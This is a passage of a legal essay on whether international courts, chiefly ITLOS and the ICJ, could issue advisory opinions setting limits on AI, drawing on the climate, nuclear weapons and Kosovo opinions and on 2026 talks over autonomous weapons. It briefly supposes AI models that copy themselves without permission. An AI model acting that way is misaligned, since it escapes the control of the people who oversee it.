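In both 2015 and 2024, the Tribunal replied that the consent of other states is not relevant because an advisory opinion is not binding and goes only to the body that asked for it. Cot thought this confused binding force with legal effect, since an opinion without any legal effect would be meaningless. His argument is stronger. In 2015 the Tribunal could at least say that the fisheries commission wanted guidance about its own actions. But COSIS asked about the obligations of every UNCLOS party, as some participants pointed out. The Tribunal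 answered that its opinion would help COSIS fulfil its mandate, which is true, but that mandate was to develop the law for everyone.

One better reply is that the Tribunal invited all UNCLOS parties to take part in the climate proceedings, and 31 of them filed written statements on time. The parties could contest any possible answer, though they could not change the question. The judges also noted that they knew of no legal dispute between COSIS members and other states that would require those states' consent. Lando adds that there is a plausible case for answering even a single state if the subject is of common interest, as climate change is. Answering a private dispute presented as a general question would be harder to defend.

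Most governments have stopped objecting to the tribunal's advisory jurisdiction. *How ITLOS Won the Battle for Advisory Jurisdiction* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 22 written statements in the fisheries proceedings supported jurisdiction, while 26 of 31 in the climate proceedings accepted it. Those 26 included statements from Britain and France, which had previously opposed it. Only China and Brazil still objected.

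The post argues that even their opposition has weakened, because in September 2023 both signed a new treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. The treaty lets the conference of its parties ask ITLOS whether a proposal before the conference complies with the treaty. China had told the Tribunal that no other agreement could give it a power that UNCLOS withheld, so its signature is awkward for that position. But a large treaty conference asking about its own proposals is much less threatening to China than a few states asking about every state's duties. The NUS Centre for International Law notes that China joined the consensus behind the General Assembly's climate request while opposing the ITLOS route.

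### The same clause for AI

Two UNCLOS parties could copy the COSIS model now by signing an agreement on AI and the sea, setting up a commission with a broad mandate, and authorising it to ask ITLOS any legal question within the scope of UNCLOS. They would have little difficulty relating the agreement to the purposes of UNCLOS, since the convention's preamble mentions international communication and the peaceful use of the oceans as well as the marine environment. They would find it harder to identify a question about AI that the Tribunal could answer from a 1982 treaty on the law of the sea.

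The coalition would also have trouble influencing the two countries with the leading AI developers. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, although it accepts much of the convention as customary international law. China is a party but denies that the full Tribunal has the authority to give advisory opinions.

Uncrewed vessels are the best candidate. Under UNCLOS, a flag state must ensure that each of its ships is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers, and must require the master to assist people in danger at sea. A commission could ask whether a state may register a ship that an AI system steers with nobody aboard, and what control a person must keep. The judges might decide that a master can work from an office on land, or that software cannot serve as one. Either opinion would address human control over an autonomous machine, which is the subject of several proposed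 red lines.

An answer from ITLOS would cover little of the law of warfare. Under UNCLOS, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. ITLOS could therefore say whether an armed vessel without a crew is a warship and so immune from other states' jurisdiction. Whether that vessel may choose and attack targets without human approval depends mainly on international humanitarian law, which ITLOS could take into account only when interpreting UNCLOS.

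Interference with seabed cables could also qualify. Under Article 113, states must make it an offence for a ship flying their flag, or a person under their jurisdiction, to break or damage a cable beneath the high seas deliberately or through culpable negligence. If an AI system steered a ship so that its anchor cut a cable, a court could not punish the software, but the commission could ask whether states must make the owner or operator criminally liable for failing to supervise it. A hacking attack that disrupted traffic but left the cable undamaged would probably fall outside Article 113. If the request followed an incident involving one country's ship, that country could argue that the request was really a lawsuit against it.

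The Tribunal could say which state is responsible for an offshore data centre. A coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over economic installations in its exclusive economic zone, while a data centre on a ship on the high seas falls under the flag state's jurisdiction. Such an opinion would help if a company moved its computers offshore to escape national AI laws. The judges could also consider whether waste heat harms marine life, because UNCLOS's definition of pollution includes energy. They could not say which AI models the company may train there, because UNCLOS has no rules about that.

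Training a dangerous model on land would not qualify, because the dangers that red lines address, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or copies itself without permission, have no particular connection with the oceans. Activity on land can qualify if it harms the sea. The climate opinion covered emissions from land on that basis, and the same reasoning would apply to emissions from the power stations that supply a data centre.

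A coalition might argue that an AI system outside human control could disable ships and ports. The WHO made a similar argument about effects when it said that nuclear weapons would overwhelm health services. ITLOS might accept a narrower question about protecting ships from such AI systems, but its answer would concern safety at sea and would not settle whether a state may allow a company to build the systems.

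## How courts decline, narrow or reword a question

Under its Statute, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) "may" give an advisory opinion, and the judges take that word to mean that they can refuse a request even when they have jurisdiction. They have never done so, but they sometimes answer a somewhat different question from the one they received, which is the more realistic risk for sponsors of a request.

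### Compelling reasons

In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice said that it should in principle answer requests for advisory opinions, because it is a UN organ and takes part in the UN's work by giving them. Only "compelling reasons" would justify a refusal. On the same day, the Court rejected a request from the WHO for lack of jurisdiction, which is separate from its discretion to refuse. The European Court of Human Rights turned away a bioethics committee's request on a similar ground in 2021.

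The judges have never listed the reasons that would count as compelling enough to decline a request. In the climate opinion, which the UN General Assembly circulated in August 2025, they wrote that their discretion to decline exists to protect the integrity of the Court's judicial function. The test is therefore whether a court can properly do what it is asked to do. The standard example of something improper comes from a dispute over a peace treaty: a court should not decide a state's dispute if that state has not agreed to go to court.

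### Eastern Carelia

In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, refused a request for an opinion about Eastern Carelia, a region on the border between Finland and Soviet Russia. Their 1920 peace treaty gave Russia parts of the region and provided for some autonomy there. The two countries later disagreed about whether a declaration that the Russian delegates made during the negotiations was part of the treaty. Finland took the matter to the League of Nations. Russia was not a member and rejected any judicial settlement, but the League's Council asked the Permanent Court for an opinion anyway.

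Priess (2026) explains in *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions* that the legal ground for the refusal was narrow. Under the League's Covenant, the Council could deal with a non-member's dispute only if that state agreed. Russia had not agreed, so the Council had no power to request an advisory opinion and the Court could not give one.

Although the judges had just said it was unnecessary to discuss whether a question about a pending dispute requires the parties' consent, they added that no state can be compelled to submit its disputes to any kind of peaceful settlement without its consent. They also said that they would have to investigate the facts, which was hard to do without Russia's participation, and that an answer would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute". Governments that want to stop an advisory opinion have quoted these remarks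 ever since.

They have had little success. In 1925 the same court gave an opinion on the League Council's role in settling the border between Turkey and Iraq, although Turkey was also outside the League and objected to the Court's involvement. In an earlier treaty, though, Turkey had accepted the Council's role. The judges answered the Council's questions but said they were not prejudging where the border should run.

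The ICJ went further in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected to a request about their own peace treaties. It held that no state can prevent an opinion that the UN considers desirable, because the opinion does not bind anyone. Since then, a lack of consent has been only a possible reason for the Court to decline a request at its discretion. Priess reduces the remaining objection to a three-part test: two states have a dispute, consent is missing, and the advisory procedure would be used to settle that dispute.

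South Africa raised the objection over Namibia in 1971, Spain over Western Sahara in 1975, Israel over its wall in the West Bank in 2004, and Britain over the Chagos Archipelago in 2019. The Court gave an opinion every time. It usually reasoned that the subject was larger than a dispute between two states. The General Assembly had, for example, dealt with decolonisation and the future of Palestine for decades. Priess thinks that by the time of the 2024 opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied territory, the judges were paying the doctrine only "lip service".

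The 1923 refusal has had few successors, for good reasons. The UN Charter has no equivalent of the Covenant's rule about non-members. The ICJ, unlike the Permanent Court, is part of the organisation that asks the questions and has a duty to cooperate with it. The remarks about consent also help objectors less than they appear to, because the judges wrote that the League's members had consented in advance by accepting the Covenant. On that reasoning, nearly every state has now accepted the advisory procedure by joining the UN.

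When the UN's founders met in San Francisco in 1945, they rejected proposals to let two or more states request an opinion together, fearing that those states could indirectly impose "a species of compulsory jurisdiction on the rest of the world". That worry is still reasonable, because a friendly majority in the General Assembly can do something similar for a single state. The Court has dealt with this mostly by interpreting questions carefully, and rarely by refusing to answer.

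### The objections of 1996

The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands all urged the ICJ not to answer the Assembly's question on nuclear weapons. The American statement covered most of their arguments: the question was vague and abstract, other UN bodies were already dealing with the subject, and an opinion would give the Assembly no practical help and might undo progress in negotiations. A request for an opinion on AI would probably face all of these objections.

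Some governments seemed to use "abstract" to mean that there was no specific dispute. The Court replied that advisory proceedings do not need one, and that it had said since 1948 that it could answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise".

Other governments feared that an abstract question would draw the judges into speculation. The Court said it would simply apply the relevant law, without needing to write "scenarios", study different types of nuclear weapon or evaluate complex technical and strategic information. This was too optimistic, because the judges later said they lacked a sufficient basis to decide on the argument, made by some nuclear powers, that a small weapon used against a remote military target might be lawful. A court asked about AI could give the same assurance and run into the same difficulty, since the lawfulness of a system may depend on details of its design and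 use.

The judges rejected the complaint that the Assembly had not explained why it wanted an opinion, replying that the Assembly decides for itself whether one is useful. They also refused to consider the political history of the request or how states had voted on it, so a narrow majority is enough to get an answer. Broad support is still worth having, however. In 2025 the Court said that the climate request's many co-sponsors and its adoption without a vote underscored states' interest in the matter.

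The argument about negotiations failed because the Court had no way to test it. The Court accepted that its opinion would become an additional element in disarmament talks. But some states predicted that it would harm the talks, others predicted the opposite, and the judges had no criteria for choosing between them. Opponents of a request on autonomous weapons would have the same problem if they argued that the long-running talks needed protection, because the request's sponsors could cite those talks as the reason for going to court.

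Some states also argued that the Court would be making law. It answered that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", even if it sometimes has to specify the scope of a rule or note a general trend. It said the objection assumed that there were no relevant rules on nuclear weapons, which it did not accept. When one participant raised the objection again in the climate proceedings, the Court replied by quoting its 1996 opinion.

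This reply works well where a large body of law plainly applies, as the law of armed conflict does to nuclear weapons. It is less convincing where states disagree about whether any law covers the subject, because a judge who specifies the scope of a very general rule can come close to making a new one. The Court repeated in its climate opinion that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". The objection would therefore be more serious for a request about self-replicating AI than for one about autonomous weapons.

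The Court decided by 13 votes to one to answer the Assembly, but warned that whether it could give a *complete* answer was "an entirely different question". A court can accept a request, reject every objection to it, and still leave the central point open, as the Court did on self-defence.

### "Permitted" or "prohibited"

The General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under international law". Several governments objected to the word "permitted" and suggested replacing it with "prohibited". They said "permitted" implied that a state needs a rule authorising it to use a weapon, when a state is free to act unless a rule forbids it.

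In the *Lotus* case of 1927, a French steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted one of the steamer's officers. France argued that Turkey had to show that international law allowed the prosecution. The Permanent Court held that Turkey needed no permission, since "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers have taken this to mean that states may do whatever international law does not forbid.

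The presumption matters most when the law is silent, because a state may then act if it needs only the absence of a ban, but not if it needs permission. In 1996 some states replied that the *Lotus* remarks were out of date or had no bearing on weapons of mass destruction.

The judges avoided the argument over the choice of word and the burden of proof that went with it. They said that the real objective of the question was clearly to determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal or illegal. The nuclear powers taking part either accepted or did not dispute that humanitarian law restricted their freedom to act, so the judges found that the argument had no "particular significance". They set aside a difference between the English and French texts in the same way. On one reading of the French, the Assembly was asking whether states could use nuclear weapons in *every* circumstance,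 to which the answer would obviously be no.

The Court answered both versions. It found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and by 11 votes to three that no rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it. But the presumption became relevant again because the judges left the self-defence question open. Judge Guillaume argued in a separate opinion that if the law gives no answer, states remain free to act as they intend. The Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, rejected that conclusion and thought international law had moved on since the *Lotus*, but the majority did not settle the matter.

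### The Kosovo question

Serbia's 2008 request is the usual example of a question too narrow for its sponsor's purposes. Kosovo had declared independence from Serbia that February, and the General Assembly asked whether the declaration by "the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was in accordance with international law. Serbia hoped for a ruling that would discourage other governments from recognising Kosovo.

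In July 2010 the Court found, by ten votes to four, that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. It called the question "narrow and specific". The General Assembly had not asked whether Kosovo was a state, whether other states could lawfully recognise it, or whether its people had a right to secede, so the judges did not answer those questions. They considered only whether issuing the declaration broke a rule, and general international law has no rule against declarations of independence.

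The judges also changed the question in two ways. They read "in accordance with international law" as "not in violation of" it. Judge Simma, who agreed with the result, objected that this brought back the *Lotus* presumption by equating the absence of a prohibition with legality. He said the Court had ignored the possibility that international law might be neutral on the declaration or might positively allow it. The Court also held that it could decide for itself who had issued the declaration, and its conclusion removed one of the best arguments against the declaration. It found that the people who issued it had not acted as the provisional institutions that the Assembly named, and so were not bound by the limits that the UN administration had placed on those institutions.

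The Court's narrow reading of the question was defensible given its wording, since a sponsor that wants to know whether secession is lawful can ask that. But Serbia ended up worse off than if there had been no opinion, because Kosovo's supporters could now quote the Court.

### How the Court read the climate question

The first part of the climate request concerned states' duties, and the second concerned the legal consequences for states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate system, particularly with respect to small island states and to present and future generations. The Court said it did not need to reformulate either part. But participants disagreed about what the words meant, and the Court can clarify a question without rewriting it.

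The Court interpreted the conduct in question broadly, to include everything states do, or fail to do, that leads to emissions harming the climate, in production as well as consumption. Some would have limited the request to activities that directly emit greenhouse gases. Most participants who replied to a judge's question on fossil fuels had said that states' duties extend to producing, licensing and subsidising them.

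The court was more cautious about legal consequences. The judges considered only the consequences of breaking the law, although some participants wanted them to cover harm from lawful activities too. They said that the Assembly had asked about consequences "in a general manner", so they would set out the rules on responsibility without identifying any state that had breached its obligations. They also did not fix the date on which states' duties began, which would be important in any claim over past emissions. They added that especially vulnerable countries are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states.

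Papadaki reports that Judge Yusuf, in his separate opinion, argued that the Court had gone beyond interpreting the question and had reformulated it, because the Assembly had meant to ask what follows when certain states harm more vulnerable and less developed ones. Papadaki finds support for this in the drafting and origins of the request, and also shows that the Court picked out five phrases in the second part of the question for analysis but left out "future generations", which the Assembly had expressly mentioned.

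The opinion was only the fifth that the ICJ had adopted unanimously, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*, yet judges who were not entirely satisfied with it attached 12 separate texts. One of them, Judge Tomka, suggested that the Court may have found it easier to agree because it wrote briefly, at the expense of its reasoning. He was criticising only the passage on whether a state can survive the loss of its territory, but his point probably applies more widely. A post on Columbia Law School's blog argues that the Court kept its principles broad and abstract to limit a political backlash, and so glossed over the most sensitive issues.

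The case for restraint is stronger on some points than on others. To hold a particular state responsible, the judges would have needed evidence of what it did, what harm resulted, and how to divide responsibility among many emitters, which the proceedings were not designed to produce. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) counts 96 states and 11 international organisations at the hearings, but none was there as a defendant. Many had also allowed the request to go ahead on the understanding that it was not an accusation against anyone. If the Court had named the largest emitters, governments would have had good reason to oppose the next request.

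Papadaki adds that general findings can be useful because others can build on them. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that helps codify international law, has already cited the opinion in its work on reparations and on due diligence. But Papadaki warns that the due diligence report refers to "factors" for judging a state's efforts without clearly identifying them.

None of this fully answers Yusuf's objection. The Court had a good reason not to assign blame, but it could have said more about what vulnerable countries are owed without naming any state that owed it to them.

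### Drafting a question about AI

The sponsors of an AI request would have to decide how closely to tie their question to real events. The 2026 war on Iran shows why this is difficult. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

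Suppose the General Assembly asked whether the United States had broken international law by relying on AI in the Minab strike. The request would nearly meet Priess's whole test, because Iran and the United States would be on opposite sides, the United States would not consent, and an answer would decide the point between them. It would also raise the problem of facts that troubled the judges in 1923, since the Pentagon holds much of the evidence and had not published its findings by late November. Iran has sued the United States at the ICJ before under a 1955 treaty, but the United States ended that treaty in 2019. An advisory request could therefore look like a substitute for a lawsuit that Iran can no longer bring.

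The Court might still answer, as it did in 2004 about Israel's wall. But in that case it could point to the UN's long responsibility for Palestine and to a large file of UN reports. It would have neither if asked about one airstrike.

The Assembly could instead ask what obligations states have when they use AI to select targets. The Court should be able to answer even though everyone would know which war had prompted the question. In 1996 the judges disregarded the political motives behind the nuclear request, and several governments' defence policies depended on the answer. The Court could describe the duties of all states, as it did on climate change, and leave Minab to any later proceedings. The United States and Iran could both submit their views.

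But such a broad question could produce an answer that changes little. The Court might say that states must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets, whatever technology they use. The governments debating AI targeting mostly accept that already. They disagree about whether a person must check each target, how long that check must take, and what the person must know about the system's errors.

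A better question would describe the conduct without naming a country. The Assembly could ask whether humanitarian law requires a person to verify, before an attack, each target an AI system recommends, and what that verification must involve. If the sponsors care especially about one element, such as the protection of schools, they should ask about it separately, because the judges in 2025 gave little attention to a phrase that appeared in a sentence with several others.

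A precise question can backfire, as Serbia's question about Kosovo did. If the Court were asked whether a specific rule requires human verification of every target, it might find that none does, and armed forces would cite that finding as permission. The sponsors would therefore do better to ask what existing obligations *require*, as the climate coalition did, than whether a practice is permitted or prohibited. The Court could then describe states' duties even if no ban exists.

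This choice of wording matters even more for red lines on what AI systems can do. In 1996 the judges could sidestep the *Lotus* presumption because the nuclear powers accepted humanitarian law. No comparable body of accepted rules covers developing self-replicating AI. If the Assembly asked whether international law prohibits such systems, the Court would probably answer that no specific prohibition exists, and a government that wanted to build one could cite that answer in its favour. The Court would find it harder to answer with a simple no if the Assembly asked what states must do to prevent these systems from harming other countries.

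## How general rules are applied to a technology they do not name

Lawmakers seldom foresee a technology, so judges usually have to apply older and more general law to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) assessed nuclear weapons under principles of warfare that mostly predated them. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered whether greenhouse gases fit the definition of pollution in a 1982 treaty that does not mention climate change.

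### The search for a specific rule

In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice began with the UN Charter, which forbids states to use or threaten force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The court noted that these provisions apply whatever the weapon. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. The judges thought that proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but that a state defending itself must also obey the law of armed conflict. They added that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be.

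The judges then looked for a rule specifically about nuclear weapons. They found none that authorised their use, and said none was needed because states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them rather than by withholding permission. The judges had just set aside the argument over the word "permitted" as insignificant. Their reasoning nonetheless gave the nuclear powers much of what they had wanted from that argument, since the outcome now depended on whether the judges could find a prohibition.

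Some states argued that nuclear weapons were already illegal as poison, under treaties of 1899, 1907 and 1925. The Court replied that states had understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had not treated them as referring to nuclear weapons. States had banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 with dedicated treaties, and in 1996 there was no equivalent for nuclear ones. (One followed in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.)

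Regional treaties kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the South Pacific. But nuclear powers that signed the treaties' protocols had reserved the right to use the weapons in some circumstances, and no party to the treaties had objected. The judges concluded that the treaties limiting nuclear weapons foreshadowed a general ban but did not amount to one.

The Court found no customary rule specifically banning nuclear weapons, because too many states relied on deterrence. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of these weapons illegal since 1961, but its resolutions did not establish such a rule. The Court accepted that a resolution can be evidence of a customary rule, depending on its content and on how states adopted it, but several of these had drawn large numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also treated the 1961 resolution as evidence against a specific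 ban, because it applied general principles of warfare to nuclear weapons, which the Assembly would not have needed to do if a specific rule had existed.

### Principles older than the weapon

With no specific rule to apply, the Court turned to international humanitarian law and identified two "cardinal" principles. Under the first, distinction, states must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. Under the second, states must not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than is needed to achieve a legitimate military objective.

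The Court also relied on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at a peace conference in 1899. Under the clause, where no treaty covers a situation, people are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read this only as a reminder that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it, while others argue that humanity and public conscience are legal standards that can outlaw a weapon by themselves. The majority treated the clause only as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

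The conferences that updated humanitarian law in 1949 and the 1970s did not address nuclear weapons. In paragraph 86 of the opinion, the Court held that the law covers them anyway. The judges wrote that its humanitarian character extends to all forms of warfare and all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". They found it significant that nobody had argued that nuclear weapons were too new for the law to apply. Russia, Britain and the United States all told the Court that the law of armed conflict governed these weapons.

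Paragraph 86 is therefore a strong precedent for any new weapon. But it concerns only humanitarian law, so it gives little support to the wider idea that old rules always cover new technology.

States agreed that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons but disagreed about what it required. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon could hit some targets, such as warships on the high seas, with few civilian casualties. Other states replied that nobody can confine the effects of a nuclear explosion to a military target. The judges found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but thought they knew too little to say that it would always break the law. They then cited each state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence, and did not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence.

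That last step is hard to follow, because humanitarian law binds attackers and defenders equally, and the Court had already said that a state acting in self-defence must comply with it. If a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, it still cannot do so when a desperate state uses it in self-defence.

### Six answers and a tie

The International Court of Justice gave its reply in six parts, lettered A to F.

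| Part | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No custom or treaty specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No custom or treaty comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11 to 3 |
| C | A nuclear threat or attack that violates the Charter's ban on force and does not meet all the requirements of self-defence is unlawful | Unanimous |
| D | Any threat or use must also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties that expressly deal with nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
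| E | Threat or use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the President's casting vote |
| F | States must pursue in good faith, and conclude, negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

Only 14 judges took part instead of the usual 15, which made a tie possible. The result exaggerates their disagreement, because they cast a single vote on both halves of answer E. Three of the seven who voted against it, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, did so because they thought using nuclear weapons was always unlawful. So ten of the 14 judges considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful.

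The General Assembly had not asked about disarmament, but the Court raised it anyway, reasoning that continued disagreement over the legal status of such deadly weapons would harm international law. It relied on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proferation Treaty, under which the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith. The Court read this as more than an obligation of conduct, or a duty to make an effort, and held that the parties also had to achieve disarmament. It set no deadline, which may have made it easier for judges who disagreed about much else to agree on this.

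### The dissents

Weeramantry argued in the longest dissent that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances. He drew on Hindu, Buddhist, Islamic and other traditions of restraint in war to show that the principles behind humanitarian law were not a recent European invention. Koroma argued that using the weapons is illegal because of their effects, whatever the circumstances. He found no exception in existing law for a state whose survival is at stake.

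Shahabuddeen doubted that sovereignty had ever included a right to do something that might destroy humanity, so in his view the lack of a specific ban was not enough to make nuclear weapons lawful. His reading of the Martens clause was also close to the ambitious one.

Vice-President Schwebel, an American, objected from the other side. He thought a nuclear attack on cities would be unlawful but a nuclear depth charge against a submarine might not be. He found it astounding that the Court had no opinion on the most important question about the use of force in its time, and said it would have done better to decline the request. Judge Oda of Japan cast the only vote against answering it.

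Judge Higgins, from Britain, accused the majority of declaring a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no answer, when a judge's job is to resolve such conflicts between principles. She also complained that the majority had listed the rules of humanitarian law without applying them step by step to show why using nuclear weapons would "generally" break them. This criticism matters most for later weapons, because a court that states principles without applying them leaves governments to apply them, and each government will usually find its own weapons lawful.

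### Greenhouse gases as marine pollution

ITLOS had an easier task in 2024 because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines the key term, "pollution of the marine environment". Under Article 1, people cause such pollution when they directly or indirectly introduce "substances or energy" into the sea and this has, or is likely to have, harmful effects such as damage to marine life, hazards to human health or interference with fishing. The Tribunal examined each element of the definition in turn.

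*Substance or energy.* Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases are substances in the ordinary sense of the word, and heat is a form of energy.

Greenhouse gas emissions meet the requirement that people introduce substances or energy into the sea, directly or indirectly. Power stations and cars release carbon dioxide into the air, and the ocean absorbs roughly a quarter of what people emit. Greenhouse gases also trap heat in the atmosphere, and more than 90 per cent of the excess heat ends up in the ocean. Carbon dioxide is the substance and heat is the energy, and the word "indirectly" covers their route through the air.

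*Harmful effects.* Dissolved carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which damages corals and shellfish. The added heat kills marine life and raises sea levels. The Tribunal based these findings on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

Greenhouse gas emissions therefore met every part of the definition. Once the Tribunal classified them as pollution, duties that states had written with oil and sewage in mind applied to them too.

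The definition of pollution could cover an unforeseen problem because its drafters defined pollution by its effects and did not limit it to a list of pollutants. The states that called nuclear weapons poison in 1996 tried the same kind of argument, but relied on words that governments had long understood more narrowly.

Some treaties would cover AI-assisted conduct as easily as UNCLOS covered emissions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents without a peaceful justification "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a pathogen that an AI model helped to design. No treaty in force has a definition that covers autonomous weapons as clearly, so a court asked about them would have to reason more as the ICJ did in 1996.

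### An autonomous weapon under the 1996 reasoning

In *Autonomous Weapons*, Lahiru Jaymanne of the University of Aberdeen starts from the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". No rule authorises such weapons, but under the Court's reasoning they do not need one.

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, has five protocols on subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomy. Opponents might compare an autonomous weapon to an anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned and which also attacks without a human decision at the time. That argument would probably fail for the same reason as the poison argument,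 since states have not treated the mine treaties as covering drones.

A customary ban on autonomous weapons is even less likely than one on nuclear weapons was in 1996. Opponents of nuclear weapons could cite fifty years in which nobody had used one. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts. A headline from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, shows how much support the subject has in the General Assembly, but a vote for more work on a possible rule is weak evidence that the rule already exists.

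Humanitarian law would therefore provide most of the answer. States may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The Court held that the fundamental rules bind every state, so this applies even to countries, such as the United States, that have not ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rule in detail. States also may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol's parties must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it.

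These rules do not imply a ban on all autonomous weapons. The judges could generalise about nuclear weapons because every nuclear explosion produces blast, heat and radiation, but autonomous weapons have only their way of choosing targets in common. The first example in *Autonomous Weapons* is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks radar installations. It may distinguish military from civilian targets well enough over a battlefield where every radar set belongs to an army. A drone that hunts individual people in a city would have to recognise, in Jaymanne's example, that a civilian who had taken part in the fighting has since stopped. The lawfulness of a weapon thus depends on its design and on where and how an army uses it, and could change with a software update.

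The rule against unnecessary suffering adds little, because a bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it. The Martens clause gives opponents a stronger argument, that public conscience rejects machines that decide to kill, and they can cite Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups in support. But if the Court used the clause as it did in 1996, it would again confirm that humanitarian law applies without adding a prohibition.

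Whether existing law already requires human control is less settled. Those who think it does can point to Additional Protocol I, which addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", wording that assumes human decision-makers. They can also argue that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes judgment. Jaymanne notes that there is no agreed mathematical formula for this that a programmer could copy. Governments that deny any such requirement can reply that commanders make the necessary decisions when they choose where, when and against what to release the weapon. Both readings are plausible, and a court could choose between them by interpreting rules that states already accept, which makes human control a better subject for an advisory opinion than a total ban.

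### Jaymanne's case for an early ruling

Jaymanne argues that the ICJ should rule on autonomous weapons, in a contentious case or an advisory opinion, before they fully replace human combatants. One reason is the loss of human judgment. Another is that investigators may be unable to inspect or understand the software behind a strike, which would make it hard to establish whether the attack was lawful. A third is a "responsibility gap", because a war crime normally requires a guilty mind and prosecutors may not find one if the machine chose the target.

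The responsibility gap is the weakest of these reasons for going to the ICJ, because the court does not try individuals and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, however they chose the target. Some of the examples are also doubtful. Jaymanne counts the American HIMARS rocket launcher as autonomous, although its crew fires at targets that people have chosen, and includes Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets but does not attack them.

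The argument about timing is much better. In 1996 the Court could not find a customary ban on nuclear weapons because powerful states had built their defence around them. Judges would have more freedom to define limits on autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them in the same way. Even so, Jaymanne doubts that the Court would give a definitive answer, given how it handled nuclear weapons.

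### The UN talks in late 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands, which chairs the group, has been revising a draft since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

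Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to begin negotiating it at a CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting, describes a proposal from 50 states, led by Ireland and including France and Germany, under which an expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. Britain did not join them. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

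The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

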